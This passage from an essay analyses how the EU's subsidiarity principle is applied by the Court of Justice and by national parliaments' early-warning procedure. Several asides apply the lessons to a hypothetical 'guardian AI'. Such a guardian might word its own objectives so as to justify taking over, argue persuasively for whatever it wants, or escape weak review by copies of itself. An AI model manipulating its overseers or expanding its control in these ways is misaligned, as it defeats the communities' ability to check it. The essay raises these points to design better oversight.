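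First, suppose the objective O is "safe products". The insufficiency test then depends on whether member states can keep dangerous ladders off the market themselves. Twenty-five of them apparently have. For the other two, someone has to find out whether the government is unable to inspect ladders or just hasn't hired inspectors. Dangerous imports are a cross-border problem, but a country can generally still keep them off its shelves to protect consumers. The full law therefore probably fails the test. The EU might still be able to justify a shared system of recall alerts, because an inspector in Finland has no easy way of learning that a ladder has just collapsed in Portugal.

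Now let O be "the same product rules everywhere". Finland can copy Portugal's rules, but it can't make the other 25 countries copy them or stop Portugal from changing them next year. So the states cannot sufficiently achieve O. The EU can, because of the scale of its action, since one regulation applies in all 27 countries at once. The law therefore passes both tests without anyone checking accident reports, and it would pass even if ladders had never caused an accident.

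This second argument would work equally well for contract law or school timetables as for ladders, because states acting separately cannot guarantee uniform rules on any subject. Anyone who writes uniformity into O has therefore decided the result of the test in advance.

Real objectives are rarely so crude, but some come close. The stated objectives of a 2013 EU banking directive are to lay down rules on access to banking and on the supervision of banks, which is more or less the directive itself. Weber cites it as an example of how general such statements are. Zoos are another example. The Commission considered withdrawing its proposal on zoo conditions, but in 1999 the member states adopted a zoo directive with a new stated aim, conserving biodiversity. It still covers how zoos house their animals. Conservation gives the EU a much better case for acting than a Danish bear's living conditions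 do, though the change need not have been made in bad faith, since zoos do breed endangered species.

### Replies to Davies

One reply relies on the word "sufficiently". Schools can give migrant children extra classes, and perhaps this is sufficient, given how much a country would lose by scrapping its own curriculum. Davies rejects this reply. In the contract case, national governments can do almost nothing about the differences between their laws, and it would be odd to call an aim sufficiently achieved when nobody has achieved it at all. Davies seems right. The real objection to the contract code is that its aim isn't worth what would be lost in achieving it, and using "sufficiently" so loosely hides that judgment.

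A better reply is to examine the objective before applying the tests. Weber proposes that Article 5(3) should first require the EU to show that its objective is legitimate. Since subsidiarity exists to protect the differences between states, any part of the objective that would erase those differences needs its own justification. Others object that the treaties contain no standard for judging objectives, and that the EU's tasks are too many and varied for courts to invent one. But courts would not need an elaborate standard to reject an objective that merely restates the measure.

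Ćapeta takes a similar line in the opinion that Maiani discusses, on the French National Assembly's challenge to an EU asylum law. She argues that harmonisation should only be a tool for reaching some distinct goal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026). The EU's institutions would have to explain why they must act in the particular case, "beyond a mere desire to harmonise". The Edinburgh guidelines already allowed harmonisation only where the treaty's objectives made it necessary, so the idea is not entirely new. Ćapeta's opinion does not bind the Court.

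For the ladders, this would mean replacing the aim of "the same rules everywhere" with the purpose those rules serve, perhaps letting a manufacturer sell one model of ladder across the EU. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't automatically require EU rules. Under the principle of mutual recognition, a product that is lawful in one member state can generally be sold in the others, even where their rules differ. If this works for ladders, the EU doesn't need a common rule about treads, though it may need one if countries keep blocking each other's ladders on safety grounds.

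But this remedy works only if somebody notices when uniformity has become part of the objective again, which is hard. Ćapeta advised the Court to uphold the asylum law, partly because migration plainly affects several countries at once. Courthouse News reports that she also quoted the Commission's claim that individual states "cannot satisfactorily reply to the need for a common EU approach". That claim would be true in any policy area, because no individual state can supply a common EU approach.

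A guardian AI's framework would have the same weakness if it let the guardian word its own objectives. The objective "No engineered pandemic escapes from a laboratory" leaves open whether a country's own inspectors are good enough. Replacing it with "Every laboratory follows the same safety procedures" would settle that question in advance, and a capable guardian could probably make the two sound equivalent. The framework could reduce the danger by stating the guardian's objectives beforehand, as outcomes for people.

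Davies would use subsidiarity only to decide who implements agreed goals, where it has done some good by encouraging the Community to write less detailed laws. To protect the states' own aims, Davies proposes a stronger form of proportionality than the treaty's. The treaty only forbids the EU to go beyond what is necessary for its objectives. This fails in the same way as subsidiarity, because identical rules are necessary if the objective is identical rules. In the stronger form, judges would also weigh the importance of the objective against the damage to national self-government. A common ladder law might well pass, because few countries care deeply about the width of a tread. A common contract code would pass only if its objective were important enough to justify the loss of 27 legal traditions.

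This is the most convincing reply, because the damage remains however the objective is described. It is also the hardest to apply. Davies concedes that judges dislike weighing one policy against another, and that governments would cite history and culture in ways that are difficult to check. A law that one country treats as a technical detail may be a matter of national identity in another, and the judges would have to decide how much of such a claim to believe.

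## How has the EU's Court of Justice enforced subsidiarity?

The Court of Justice has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. Governments and companies have brought such challenges since the 1990s, and the Court has rejected every one it has decided, often in a few paragraphs. It has been willing to overrule the legislature on other grounds, annulling laws because the EU had no power to pass them or because legislators couldn't produce the facts behind them.

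The Court has heard few challenges based on subsidiarity. In *Subsidiarity: A Political and Legal Analysis* (2012), the Oxford law professor Paul Craig found barely more than ten real ones in nearly two decades. There have been more since, though the total depends on whether one includes cases in which a party mentions subsidiarity only in passing. According to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), the national parliaments' early-warning procedure had led to just two cases, and the Court found no breach in either.

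The EU's lower court, the General Court, also hears some disputes. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) describes one involving Crown, a packaging company. At a national authority's request, the Commission had taken over a competition case that the authority was already working on. The General Court found no breach of subsidiarity.

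### From working hours to menthol cigarettes

In 1996 the Court ruled on Britain's challenge to the Working Time Directive, which capped the average working week at 48 hours and guaranteed four weeks' paid holiday. The Council had adopted the directive by majority vote, using a power over health and safety at work. Britain argued, among other things, that nobody had shown why working hours needed European rules. The Court replied that the Council had decided to improve workers' protection and harmonise conditions, and that doing so through common minimum standards necessarily required Community-wide action. That reasoning would justify common standards on any subject, because it treats the aim of having them as the reason European action is needed.

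Britain won one small point. The Court struck out the directive's provision that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday, because the Council hadn't explained why Sunday had more to do with health than any other day. It didn't require the Council to explain why the rules should be made at European level.

A year later Germany lost a case about bank deposits. The directive required every country to have a scheme that would repay customers of a failed bank, up to a limit of at least 20,000 ecus (the ecu was the euro's predecessor). Germany complained only that the legislators hadn't explained why the directive complied with subsidiarity, not that it breached the principle. The Court ruled that they didn't have to mention subsidiarity by name, and found enough of an explanation in the recitals, the list of reasons at the start of an EU law. There the legislators had explained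 that savers needed a minimum of protection wherever in the Community their money was, and that an earlier recommendation to the states had not fully worked.

The failed recommendation is decent evidence, because it shows that the states had a chance to act and some didn't take it. The Court's conclusion may well have been right, but the Court required legislators to write down very little.

In 2002 British American Tobacco and another cigarette company challenged a directive that limited tar, enlarged health warnings and banned words such as "light" and "mild" from packets. The Court confirmed that subsidiarity applies to laws on the single market, which some lawyers had doubted. It then held that the directive met the test because it aimed to remove trade barriers caused by differences between national rules, while protecting health, and the states couldn't do this individually. As proof,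 the Court pointed to how differently their laws had developed. This argument is worrying because laws usually do develop differently when countries govern themselves, and subsidiarity can hardly protect those differences if they count as proof that the states have failed.

The Court gave a better argument in 2010, when Vodafone and other mobile operators challenged an EU cap on roaming charges. The cap covered both the wholesale price a foreign network charges the traveller's own operator and the retail price the traveller pays. The operators said national regulators could deal with retail prices. The Court answered that the two prices depend on each other, so the legislature could reasonably regulate them together. No single state could do that, since a Belgian regulator has no power over what a Spanish network charges a Belgian operator. The Court therefore didn't need to treat uniformity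 as the goal.

Estonia's 2015 case concerned a new accounting directive that limited what governments could require small companies to report. Estonia already had an efficient electronic reporting system and complained that the legislators hadn't considered its situation. The Court answered that one state's particular situation cannot invalidate an EU law, even if that state is closer than the others to the EU's objective. Ćapeta (2026) repeats this answer in *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta*, her Opinion on the French asylum case.

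This is understandable for legislation, since a law with an exception for every well-run country would be unreadable. It would be a much worse rule for a guardian AI, which could decide case by case. If most countries inspected their laboratories badly, a guardian that followed this rule could take over inspections in every country, including one that did them perfectly.

The Court's most revealing judgment came in May 2016, when it upheld the EU's ban on cigarettes with characterising flavours, including menthol. Poland, where menthol was unusually popular, had asked the Court to annul the ban. It argued that only a few countries had many menthol smokers, so those countries could handle the health problem themselves. The Court replied that the directive containing the ban had two connected aims, easier trade and better health. It was prepared to assume that the states might achieve the health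 aim better, but leaving it to them would mean that some allowed flavoured cigarettes while others banned them, which would defeat the trade aim.

On the same day, the Court rejected similar arguments in a case that Philip Morris had started in England. It described its task as checking whether the legislature was "entitled to consider", on the basis of a detailed statement, that the EU could better achieve the objective, a test that leaves the legislature room for judgment.

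### How lenient the review is

Under the manifest-error standard, the Court decides only whether the legislature was plainly wrong to think the EU needed to act. Suppose the judges read every accident report on stepladders and concluded that national inspectors could probably cope. They would annul the ladder law if they were applying the insufficiency test themselves, but under the manifest-error standard they would uphold it, because a sensible legislature could have read the same reports and disagreed.

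According to Ćapeta, the Court should in principle accept the institutions' conclusion if they can show it is rational. Otherwise the judges would be making policy. This standard is even easier to meet when a problem crosses borders. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general in the menthol case, thought there was a strong presumption in favour of EU action in such cases.

The duty to give reasons is light too. The Court requires the legislative documents, taken together, to clearly show the advantages of acting at EU level. It reads them in context and has accepted laws that never mention subsidiarity. A recital that merely repeats the treaty's wording can therefore be enough if the Commission's original proposal gives further reasons.

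These two kinds of leniency reinforce each other, because judges have little to test when legislators give thin reasons, and legislators have little cause to give better ones while the test stays lenient. A guardian AI would probably meet both standards easily, since it could produce a rational argument for nearly anything it wanted to do.

### The laws that the Court did annul

By contrast, the Court has enforced other limits on the EU's powers. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising. The EU had no power to harmonise national health policy, so it had used its power over the single market. Germany objected, and the Court agreed that this power covers only measures that genuinely improve how the market works. A ban on adverts in magazines might do so, because magazines cross borders. But the directive also covered posters, ashtrays and café parasols, and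 banning adverts on those did nothing for trade. Germany had also pleaded subsidiarity, but the Court had no need to consider it.

In response to the judgment, the EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, aimed mainly at advertising in the press, on the radio and on the internet, and at the sponsorship of cross-border events. The Court upheld it. But legislators also learned how to word laws to satisfy the Court. In *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011), the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill describes the Court's case law as having become a "drafting guide". Laws now tend to include the necessary wording about obstacles to trade, and annulments on this ground have remained rare.

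The Court still annuls EU legislation in some cases. In November 2025 it annulled parts of a directive on minimum wages that Denmark had challenged. The treaty excludes pay from the EU's powers over social policy, so the Court struck out the list of criteria that countries with a legal minimum wage had to use when setting it, and a rule that stopped automatic indexation from lowering it. The Court upheld the rest of the directive.

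Denmark's case was easier to judge than most subsidiarity cases. The treaty's exclusion of pay gives the Court a fairly definite limit to apply, even if people disagree about exactly where it lies, while the words "sufficiently" and "better" in the subsidiarity test give it almost none. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the advertising case had to decide an economic question, whether ashtrays affect trade between countries.

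The most useful comparison is an October 2024 judgment on the Mobility Package, a set of EU laws on road haulage. One rule required trucks in international transport to return to a base in their company's home country every eight weeks, which was expensive for hauliers in countries such as Lithuania and Bulgaria, whose trucks often work far away. The European Commission hadn't proposed the rule. By its account, negotiators added it later, and several states then challenged it as disproportionate.

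The Court said that the legislature has wide discretion in such matters but must be able to produce, clearly and unequivocally, the basic facts on which it relied. Those facts could come from an impact assessment or any other source. The legislature couldn't show that it had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate, so the Court annulled the rule without having to decide whether it was proportionate.

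This approach lets judges be strict without claiming to know more about trucking than the legislature does. Nothing obvious stops them from using it for subsidiarity too. Protocol No 2 requires a detailed statement on both subsidiarity and proportionality, with figures where possible. A court that demands data to justify an eight-week rule could therefore also demand data to support the claim that the 27 national governments couldn't have written their own rules.

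It would probably catch late amendments most often, because the Commission's statement covers the proposal but not what negotiators add to it. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to extend its subsidiarity check to the negotiated text when the amendments require it.

### The first case from a national parliament

Since the Lisbon Treaty, a national parliament or one of its chambers has been able to bring a subsidiarity case, which its government must forward to the Court. No parliament used this power until August 2024, when the French National Assembly challenged the EU's new regulation on asylum and migration management. The French constitution allows 60 deputies to start such a case, and 88 of the 577 deputies, including Marine Le Pen, requested this one. The government pointed out that the action came from the Assembly and not from France.

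The regulation obliges every member state to help others under heavy migratory pressure. Each state is free to choose whether to take in some of the asylum seekers, pay money, or send staff and equipment. The Assembly claimed that the scheme forces states to admit people at the expense of their sovereignty, identity and security. The option to pay weakens this claim considerably, though the Assembly replied that every option is a burden.

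Ćapeta sorted the Assembly's arguments into five claims and found only one admissible, the claim that the states, alone or together, could have handled the arrival of so many people better than the EU. In two others, the Assembly argued that public order and national security belong to the states, which is an argument about conferral. Its complaint about the financial cost concerned proportionality. Its complaint that nobody had shown relocation to be useful also concerned proportionality, unless the Assembly meant to attack the regulation's objective, in which case it concerned conferral.

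Her reasoning follows the treaty closely. Protocol No 2 gives parliaments a court action about subsidiarity and nothing else. In the early 2000s the European Convention, an assembly made up mostly of national and European parliamentarians, rejected proposals to let parliaments enforce the other two principles. But for its other claims, the Assembly would have to sue as a company or private citizen does, under conditions that are much harder to meet. Most parliamentarians who object to an EU law object to its content or its cost, and the one court action designed for them covers neither.

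In one of the inadmissible arguments, the Assembly said that the regulation's objective, a common asylum policy, was contrary to subsidiarity. This is close to Davies's complaint that subsidiarity takes the higher level's goals for granted. Ćapeta in effect confirms that it does. If the EU has power over a field, it may choose its objective there, and subsidiarity concerns only whether the EU needs to act to reach that objective.

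Her only limit on the choice is that legislators may not treat harmonisation as the goal. She agrees with the scholars who say that the earlier case law made judicial review meaningless by accepting such goals. For a single market law, legislators would have to show that real barriers exist and that common rules are the best way to remove them. The Working Time judgment would look rather different under this approach, because the Court would have had to ask what harmonising working hours was meant to achieve.

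She also wants the EU institutions to give reasons specific to each law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), a press release, calls this a "tailor made" justification, rather than a formulaic one, and says it would "force institutions to meaningfully assess" whether the EU must act. The judges would still apply the manifest-error standard, but they would have specific reasons to apply it to.

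This is a good proposal, but its first application was lenient. Ćapeta conceded that the regulation's recital on subsidiarity is largely formulaic. The Commission had carried out no impact assessment, so she relied on its explanation of the proposal, a study for the European Parliament that found "a common approach to a common European problem", and policy papers going back to 1986. She concluded that the reasons did not seem unreasonable and that the Assembly had offered nothing against them.

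In an interview with Courthouse News, the law professor Elspeth Guild praised the Opinion for examining the evidence instead of accepting the institutions' word. That praise is fair when the Opinion is compared with the 1996 judgment. But a study that describes something as a common problem does little to show whether separate governments could solve it. If these documents are sufficient evidence, most EU laws will pass the subsidiarity test.

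The result is hard to fault, because Greece can't oblige France to share the work of processing asylum claims, and the Assembly never explained how separate national policies would do it. In the same Courthouse News article, Francesco Maiani called the action "more theatrical gesture than legal action proper". The case was therefore a poor test of how strict the new approach could be.

Two steps in the Opinion would cause problems in stronger cases. Ćapeta thinks that fixing problems left by earlier EU legislation seems in itself to call for EU action, especially if the problems come from states doing too little. That must sometimes be right, since a badly designed EU scheme may need an EU repair. But it also means that each law helps to justify the next, and that states become less likely to pass the insufficiency test every time the EU enters a field.

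The other concerns cooperation. The Opinion compares EU action only with states acting alone because, in her view, the states created the EU to act together. She adds that the EU's procedures have democratic legitimacy through the Council and the European Parliament, which makes them preferable to deals between governments. This reasoning is sensible for the EU but would make a bad rule for a guardian AI, because voluntary agreement among communities is the most obvious alternative to action by the guardian. A rule that ignored this alternative would make the communities look much more helpless than they are.

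The Court had apparently not ruled by late August 2026, when eucrim's online case tracker, *Case C-553/24*, still listed the Opinion as the latest step. The regulation is already in operation. According to Vie publique's *Pacte de l'Union européenne sur la migration et l'asile en 7 questions*, the wider migration pact largely took effect on June 12, 2026, eight days after the Opinion.

### Why has the Court been so restrained?

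The Court may never have annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity because the laws it reviewed complied. The Commission may drop its worst proposals before anybody can sue, as it did with vehicle number plates, and lawyers naturally lead with the arguments most likely to win. Craig takes this possibility seriously, and critics of the Court should too. But the Court's reasoning is a bigger problem than its record. Its arguments in the working time and menthol cases would uphold practically any harmonising law, including one that plainly breached subsidiarity.

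A common defence of the Court is that subsidiarity is a political question. Whether national inspectors are good enough depends on forecasts, costs and how much risk people will accept, and judges have no special skill at assessing these. This defence clearly has some merit. Ćapeta quotes a scholarly description of the dilemma, in which a court must rule on a complex socio-economic calculation if it examines the evidence closely, but makes the treaty's requirement empty if it doesn't.

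In the Mobility Package judgment, the Court annulled the rule on how often trucks must go home without deciding how often they should, which is also a political question. So the political nature of subsidiarity may explain why the judges won't make the calculation themselves, but it doesn't explain why they have accepted so little evidence that anybody else had made it.

The undefined objective explains more. If legislators may describe their aim as common rules, a challenger will lose even with better judges or tougher standards of proof. This fits the cases well, since the Court has repeatedly relied on the need for uniformity, and its argument was most convincing in the roaming case, where it could point to something other than uniformity. It also fits the success of challenges based on conferral, where the judges compare the law with treaty limits that legislators can't rewrite. It doesn't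 explain why the Court kept accepting such objectives when critics had been pointing out the problem for decades.

Some of those critics think the explanation is the Court's own position. It is an EU institution, its authority grows with the reach of EU law, and the treaties it interprets refer to an ever closer union. In *Stop the European Court of Justice* (2008), Roman Herzog, a former German president who had led Germany's constitutional court, and the economist Lüder Gerken accused the Court of undermining the member states' powers. They wanted a separate court to decide disputes over which powers belong to the EU and which to the member states. Joseph Weiler had suggested a constitutional council made up largely of judges from the national constitutional courts in *The European Union Belongs to Its Citizens* (1997).

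The charge that the Court is simply biased towards expanding the EU's powers is too strong. National governments choose the judges, one from each country, for renewable six-year terms, so a judge who wants another term has some reason to please the government at home. A court determined to expand the EU's powers would not have annulled the advertising ban or parts of the minimum wage directive.

Still, the Court treats national and EU laws differently. In 2015 it considered Scotland's plan for a minimum price for alcohol, which could restrict imports. It told the British courts to examine objectively whether the evidence supported the plan, and whether higher taxes could protect health with less harm to trade. The Court thus required close scrutiny of a difficult social policy, but it has reviewed the EU's own health laws less strictly. Some of this difference is defensible, because a national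 rule can hurt foreign producers who have no vote in that country, while all the member states have a say in an EU law. But the Court's position as an EU institution probably also influences which questions it considers too political to ask.

So the objective probably explains most of the individual defeats, and the Court's position may help explain why it took so long for anyone inside it to say that harmonisation can't be an end in itself. The second point is more alarming for a guardian AI. At least the lower level chose the Court's judges. A guardian reviewed by another copy of the same system, or by a panel that depended on it for all its information, would be checked much less.

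### Would stricter review work?

Mattias Kumm (2006), in *Constitutionalising Subsidiarity in Integrated Markets*, wants judges to treat subsidiarity as a form of proportionality. They would ask whether the EU has a legitimate purpose, whether it needs to act to achieve that purpose, and whether the benefits justify the loss of national self-government. Davies proposes a similar test, but Kumm thinks judges can apply it through subsidiarity itself.

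The EU's menthol ban would have been a good test of Kumm's approach. Besides finding that different national rules hinder trade, judges would have had to ask how much trade there was in menthol cigarettes, how much a common ban helped it, and whether this was worth overriding Poland on what adults there may smoke. The ban might still have survived, since menthol may make it easier for teenagers to start smoking and packets are easy to carry across a border, but the Court would have had to give those reasons. The drawback is that the last question has no obvious unit of measurement, so two honest judges could easily reach opposite answers.

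Craig's proposal would require less of the judges, because they would check the Commission's work instead of doing their own, as they did with the trucks. The Commission already writes impact assessments for its major proposals, and these have to address subsidiarity. Craig would have the Court read them critically and be ready to annul a law if the case for EU action was missing or unconvincing.

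Of the two, Craig's is the one the Court could adopt now. It fits the treaty and the Mobility Package judgment, and Ćapeta's tailor-made reasons are a step towards it. Its weakness is that it rewards good paperwork. If the Court began annulling laws for poor assessments, the Commission's thousands of capable officials would write better assessments, whether or not the laws improved. The judgments would add to the drafting guide that Weatherill describes. Some of the improvement would be real, because an official who has to collect figures on national inspectors may discover that they are doing fine. But judges would need a way to tell an honest assessment from one that is merely well argued, perhaps by hearing from the states' own experts, and this gets harder the better the author is at arguing.

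A stronger argument for deference than the judges' lack of expertise is that national governments have mostly agreed to the laws being challenged. Most EU laws need the votes of at least 55 per cent of those governments in the Council, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a state that sues has usually been outvoted. Annulling the menthol ban to protect national self-government would also overrule the many governments that wanted the ban. Strict review could give every outvoted minority a second chance to block a law, and the French case shows that fewer than a sixth of one chamber's members can be enough to start a challenge.

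This is a good reason for some deference, but it depends entirely on the Council. Nobody has proposed that a guardian AI should need the votes of most communities each time it acts, so a court reviewing the guardian could not defer for the same reason. Even in the EU, the reason is limited, because ministers sometimes find it convenient to agree in Brussels to something they would struggle to get through their own parliament. A Council vote then shows that the government consented, but the parliament may have lost a decision that used to be its own.

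## What has the national parliaments' early-warning procedure achieved?

Between 2010 and 2024 national parliaments sent 528 reasoned opinions against EU proposals. Three proposals drew enough opinions to trigger a yellow card. The Commission withdrew one of them, which would probably have failed anyway. The procedure has some value because it makes the Commission explain itself, but it has given parliaments very little power to keep the EU out of matters they could handle themselves.

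The procedure lets a parliament object directly, before a law passes, even if its own minister is ready to vote for the law in Brussels.

### How the procedure works

The Commission sends each proposal to all the national parliaments, except in fields of exclusive competence. Each parliament then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion explaining why it thinks the proposal breaches subsidiarity.

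The eight weeks begin only when the proposal is available in every official language, which can give parliaments much more time. The European Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025), a letter dated September 4, started the eight-week period for a proposal dated July 16. The deadline fell at the end of October, fifteen weeks after the proposal's date. The Commission also does not count the days from December 20 to January 10.

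Every national parliament has two votes. If it has two chambers, each gets one vote and can object without the other. With 27 member states there are 54 votes in all, which gives these thresholds:

| Result | Votes needed out of 54 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | 18 (one third) | The proposer must review the draft, then keep, change or withdraw it and give reasons |
| Yellow card on police or criminal justice cooperation | 14 (one quarter, rounded up) | The same |
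| Orange card, for ordinary legislation only | 28 (more than half) | The Commission must review the draft, and if it keeps it, the Council or the European Parliament can stop it early |

After an orange card, either 15 of the 27 governments in the Council or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament could stop the proposal. No proposal has ever drawn one. The European Commission has also promised to reply jointly to all the objectors when a proposal draws at least seven votes.

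Parliaments representing a small share of the EU's population can trigger a yellow card. Malta's single chamber has two votes, while the German Bundestag has one. The nine smallest member states, with about 20 million of the EU's 450 million people, could trigger a yellow card by themselves.

Yellow cards are rare because many parliaments must object to the same proposal. If each of the 27 parliaments independently had a one-in-ten chance of objecting to any given proposal, nine or more would object to about one proposal in 1,100. The real chance of an objection is much lower, so a yellow card practically requires either an organiser or an interest that many countries share.

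Pooling the votes also weakens the position of the country with the best case. Estonia, which lost in court despite its efficient reporting system, would also fail under this procedure unless about eight other parliaments complained too. A guardian AI under the same rule would only have to reply to a community in that position.

### How often parliaments object

The European Commission's report on 2024 gives the number of reasoned opinions for each year since the procedure began:

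| Year | Opinions | Year | Opinions | Year | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 | 2015 | 8 | 2020 | 9 |
| 2011 | 64 | 2016 | 65 | 2021 | 16 |
| 2012 | 70 | 2017 | 52 | 2022 | 32 |
| 2013 | 84 | 2018 | 37 | 2023 | 22 |
| 2014 | 21 | 2019 | 0 | 2024 | 14 |

National parliaments sent an average of 63 reasoned opinions a year from 2010 to 2013, and about 20 a year from 2020 to 2023. Neither period includes 2014, 2019 or 2024, when numbers were low because one Commission was handing over to the next and there were fewer new proposals.

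IPEX, the platform through which the parliaments exchange documents, lists 18 reasoned opinions for 2025. This figure is not fully comparable with the Commission's series, which counts the opinions the Commission receives under the protocol. IPEX counts the files that parliaments uploaded and labelled as reasoned opinions, with a transmission date in 2025, even if the procedure started in 2024. The Commission's own report on 2025 was published on November 26, 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Subsidiariedad y relaciones con los Parlamentos nacionales 2025* (2026), and the report's total may differ a little from IPEX's.

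The number of opinions is also only a rough guide to how many proposals parliaments object to. In 2021 the Irish parliament sent two opinions on a package of climate laws, each covering six proposals (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2022)366*, 2022).

Recent objections have been far too scattered to produce a yellow card. The most contested proposal of 2024 was BEFIT, a plan for common rules on large companies' taxable profits. The Irish, Maltese and Swedish parliaments objected, casting six votes in total, one short of a joint reply and twelve short of a yellow card.

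In 2025 no proposal drew more than two reasoned opinions. Four drew two each, on subjects as different as critical medicines and fisheries statistics. Of these, a plan to phase out Russian gas came closest to forcing a review, with four votes against it from the single-chamber parliaments of Hungary and Slovakia.

Parliaments are still interested in EU law, but they comment on it mostly outside the early-warning procedure, through the "political dialogue". This is an exchange of letters with the Commission that began in 2006, in which parliaments can comment on anything they like. IPEX counted 377 such files for 2025, about twenty for every reasoned opinion. Reasoned opinions fell from 14 per cent of everything parliaments sent the Commission in 2013 to under 6 per cent in 2024.

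National parliaments may be complaining less because proposals have improved. The Commission cites research for the European Parliament that found a steady rise in the quality of the subsidiarity analysis in Commission impact assessments. Alternatively, parliaments may have learned that complaining is useless. The numbers are consistent with both explanations, but the history of the three yellow cards makes the second hard to dismiss.

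### Monti II and the right to strike (2012)

In 2007 the Court of Justice alarmed trade unions by ruling in two cases that strikes and blockades could unlawfully restrict companies' freedom to do business across borders. One case involved a Finnish ferry company that wanted to move a ship to the Estonian flag and hire a cheaper crew. The other involved a Latvian builder that faced a union blockade while working on a school in Sweden. To calm the unions, the Commission proposed a short regulation in March 2012 that gave the right to strike and companies' economic freedoms equal status. People called it Monti II because an earlier regulation associated with Mario Monti, a former commissioner, had contained a similar clause.

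Twelve chambers objected. Together they had 19 of the 54 votes, one more than they needed. Many pointed out that the treaty excludes the right to strike from the EU's powers over social policy. Several doubted that the Commission could avoid this exclusion by using the treaty clause for cases where no other power is available. Others thought the regulation added nothing, because it mostly restated what the Court had already decided.

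The political scientist Ian Cooper (2015), in *A Yellow Card for the Striker*, gives much of the credit to the Danish parliament, which took the initiative and pressed others to join. Persuading them was easier because COSAC, the conference of the parliaments' European affairs committees, happened to meet in Copenhagen during the eight weeks.

The Commission withdrew the proposal that September. It denied any breach of subsidiarity and said that the regulation was unlikely to win enough support in the Council and the European Parliament. It was probably right about the support. The legal basis it had chosen required unanimity in the Council, so any one government could have blocked the regulation, and neither unions nor employers were enthusiastic. The yellow card probably made Monti II fail sooner and more publicly, but the regulation seems very unlikely to have become law even without the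 card.

### The European Public Prosecutor's Office (2013)

In July 2013 the Commission proposed an office to investigate and prosecute fraud against the EU's budget. National prosecutors handled such cases, some much more vigorously than others.

Fourteen chambers from eleven countries objected, with 18 votes. Croatia had just joined, which brought the total to 56 votes and the lower threshold for criminal justice to 14. Under the ordinary threshold of a third, then 19 votes, the objections would have fallen one short.

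Several parliaments argued that national prosecutors could do the work with help from the EU's existing bodies for coordinating prosecutions and investigating fraud. They said the Commission hadn't given those arrangements a proper chance. Some also disliked the new office's proposed exclusive power over these crimes and its rather centralised structure.

The Commission replied after about a month that it would keep the proposal unchanged. It argued that the uneven record of national prosecutors was itself the problem and that no state could solve it alone.

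The Council then changed the plan considerably. It put a college of prosecutors, one from each participating state, at the top of the office, and it let the office share its power with national authorities. Both changes answered complaints in the reasoned opinions, but the French and German governments had also wanted a college, and governments are usually reluctant to give up criminal cases. The parliaments may have strengthened their ministers' bargaining position, but they probably did little more than that.

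Since the governments couldn't agree unanimously, 20 of them went ahead in 2017 without the others. The European Parliament lists this as the outcome of the yellow card. But the treaty required unanimity and let a smaller group proceed without it, so the same result could have happened if no parliament had objected. The unwilling countries stayed out because their governments could refuse, which governments can't do with most EU laws.

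### Posted workers (2016)

A posted worker is someone sent by their employer to work temporarily in another country, such as a Polish plasterer whose firm has a contract in Belgium. Under the 1996 rules, the firm had to pay at least the Belgian minimum wage. In March 2016 the Commission proposed that posted workers get the same pay as local workers, including bonuses and allowances.

Fourteen chambers from eleven countries objected again. This time they had 22 of the 56 votes, above the threshold of 19. Ten of the countries were in central or eastern Europe, where wages were lower and many workers went west. The other was Denmark, where unions and employers set pay with little state involvement.

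The objectors said that lower wages were a legitimate advantage in a single market, that pay was a national matter, and that an earlier directive on enforcing the old rules hadn't taken full effect. The last complaint was the closest to a subsidiarity objection, because it cast doubt on whether anyone knew yet that more EU action was necessary.

In July the Commission kept the proposal unchanged. It argued that posting workers abroad is cross-border by definition, so national rules could not settle the matter. The directive passed in 2018 with a stricter time limit. Most of the host country's labour law would apply to posted workers after 12 months, or 18 with an extension, instead of the 24 the Commission had proposed. The objecting parliaments thus ended up with a law they liked even less, although most of their governments did not vote against it. The European Parliament says this yellow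 card had no effect.

In all three cases, the strength of the subsidiarity argument had little to do with whether the objection succeeded. The objection to the prosecutor's office had the strongest subsidiarity argument, because there was evidence on both sides about whether national prosecutors could protect EU money, but the Commission rejected it within weeks. The Commission withdrew only Monti II, where the subsidiarity argument was weak because no national parliament can overrule the Court's interpretation of EU law.

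### Why do parliaments object so rarely?

The usual explanation is lack of time, and the eight-week deadline is a real burden. In that time a committee has to notice the proposal, understand it, draft an opinion and persuade other parliaments to do the same. In some countries the whole chamber must also vote. But parliaments met the deadline in all three yellow-card cases, and four more weeks probably would not have produced another twelve votes against BEFIT.

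Staff shortages matter more for small parliaments. IPEX recorded 1,201 EU documents in 2025, and Luxembourg's 60 deputies receive the same proposals as the Bundestag's 630. But a parliament with enough staff may still find nothing to object to. The Spanish parliament sent 73 contributions to the political dialogue in 2025 and only one reasoned opinion. According to the Commission's report on 2024, Spain's contributions that year were mainly checks on whether proposals complied with subsidiarity and proportionality. This suggests that Spain's parliamentarians check proposals often and usually conclude that the EU may act.

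A few chambers raise most of the objections. In 2024 only 8 of the 39 chambers sent any reasoned opinions, and the Swedish parliament sent 6 of the 14. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles* (2025) lists Swedish objections to proposals on subjects ranging from company taxation and police cooperation to traineeships and information services for river boats. Swedish law requires parliamentary committees to check every draft for subsidiarity, so these objections are partly routine. Sweden was the only country to object to five of the six proposals.

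By contrast, the Danish parliament, which organised much of the first yellow card, sent no reasoned opinions in 2024 or 2025 and took no part in the written political dialogue. Its members still take an interest in EU policy. Their European affairs committee tells ministers what they may agree to before they negotiate in the Council, and instructing a minister who is about to vote has more effect than writing to the Commission. Parliaments with this kind of control have less need of the early-warning procedure. In parliaments without it, the governing parties may be reluctant to contradict their own minister.

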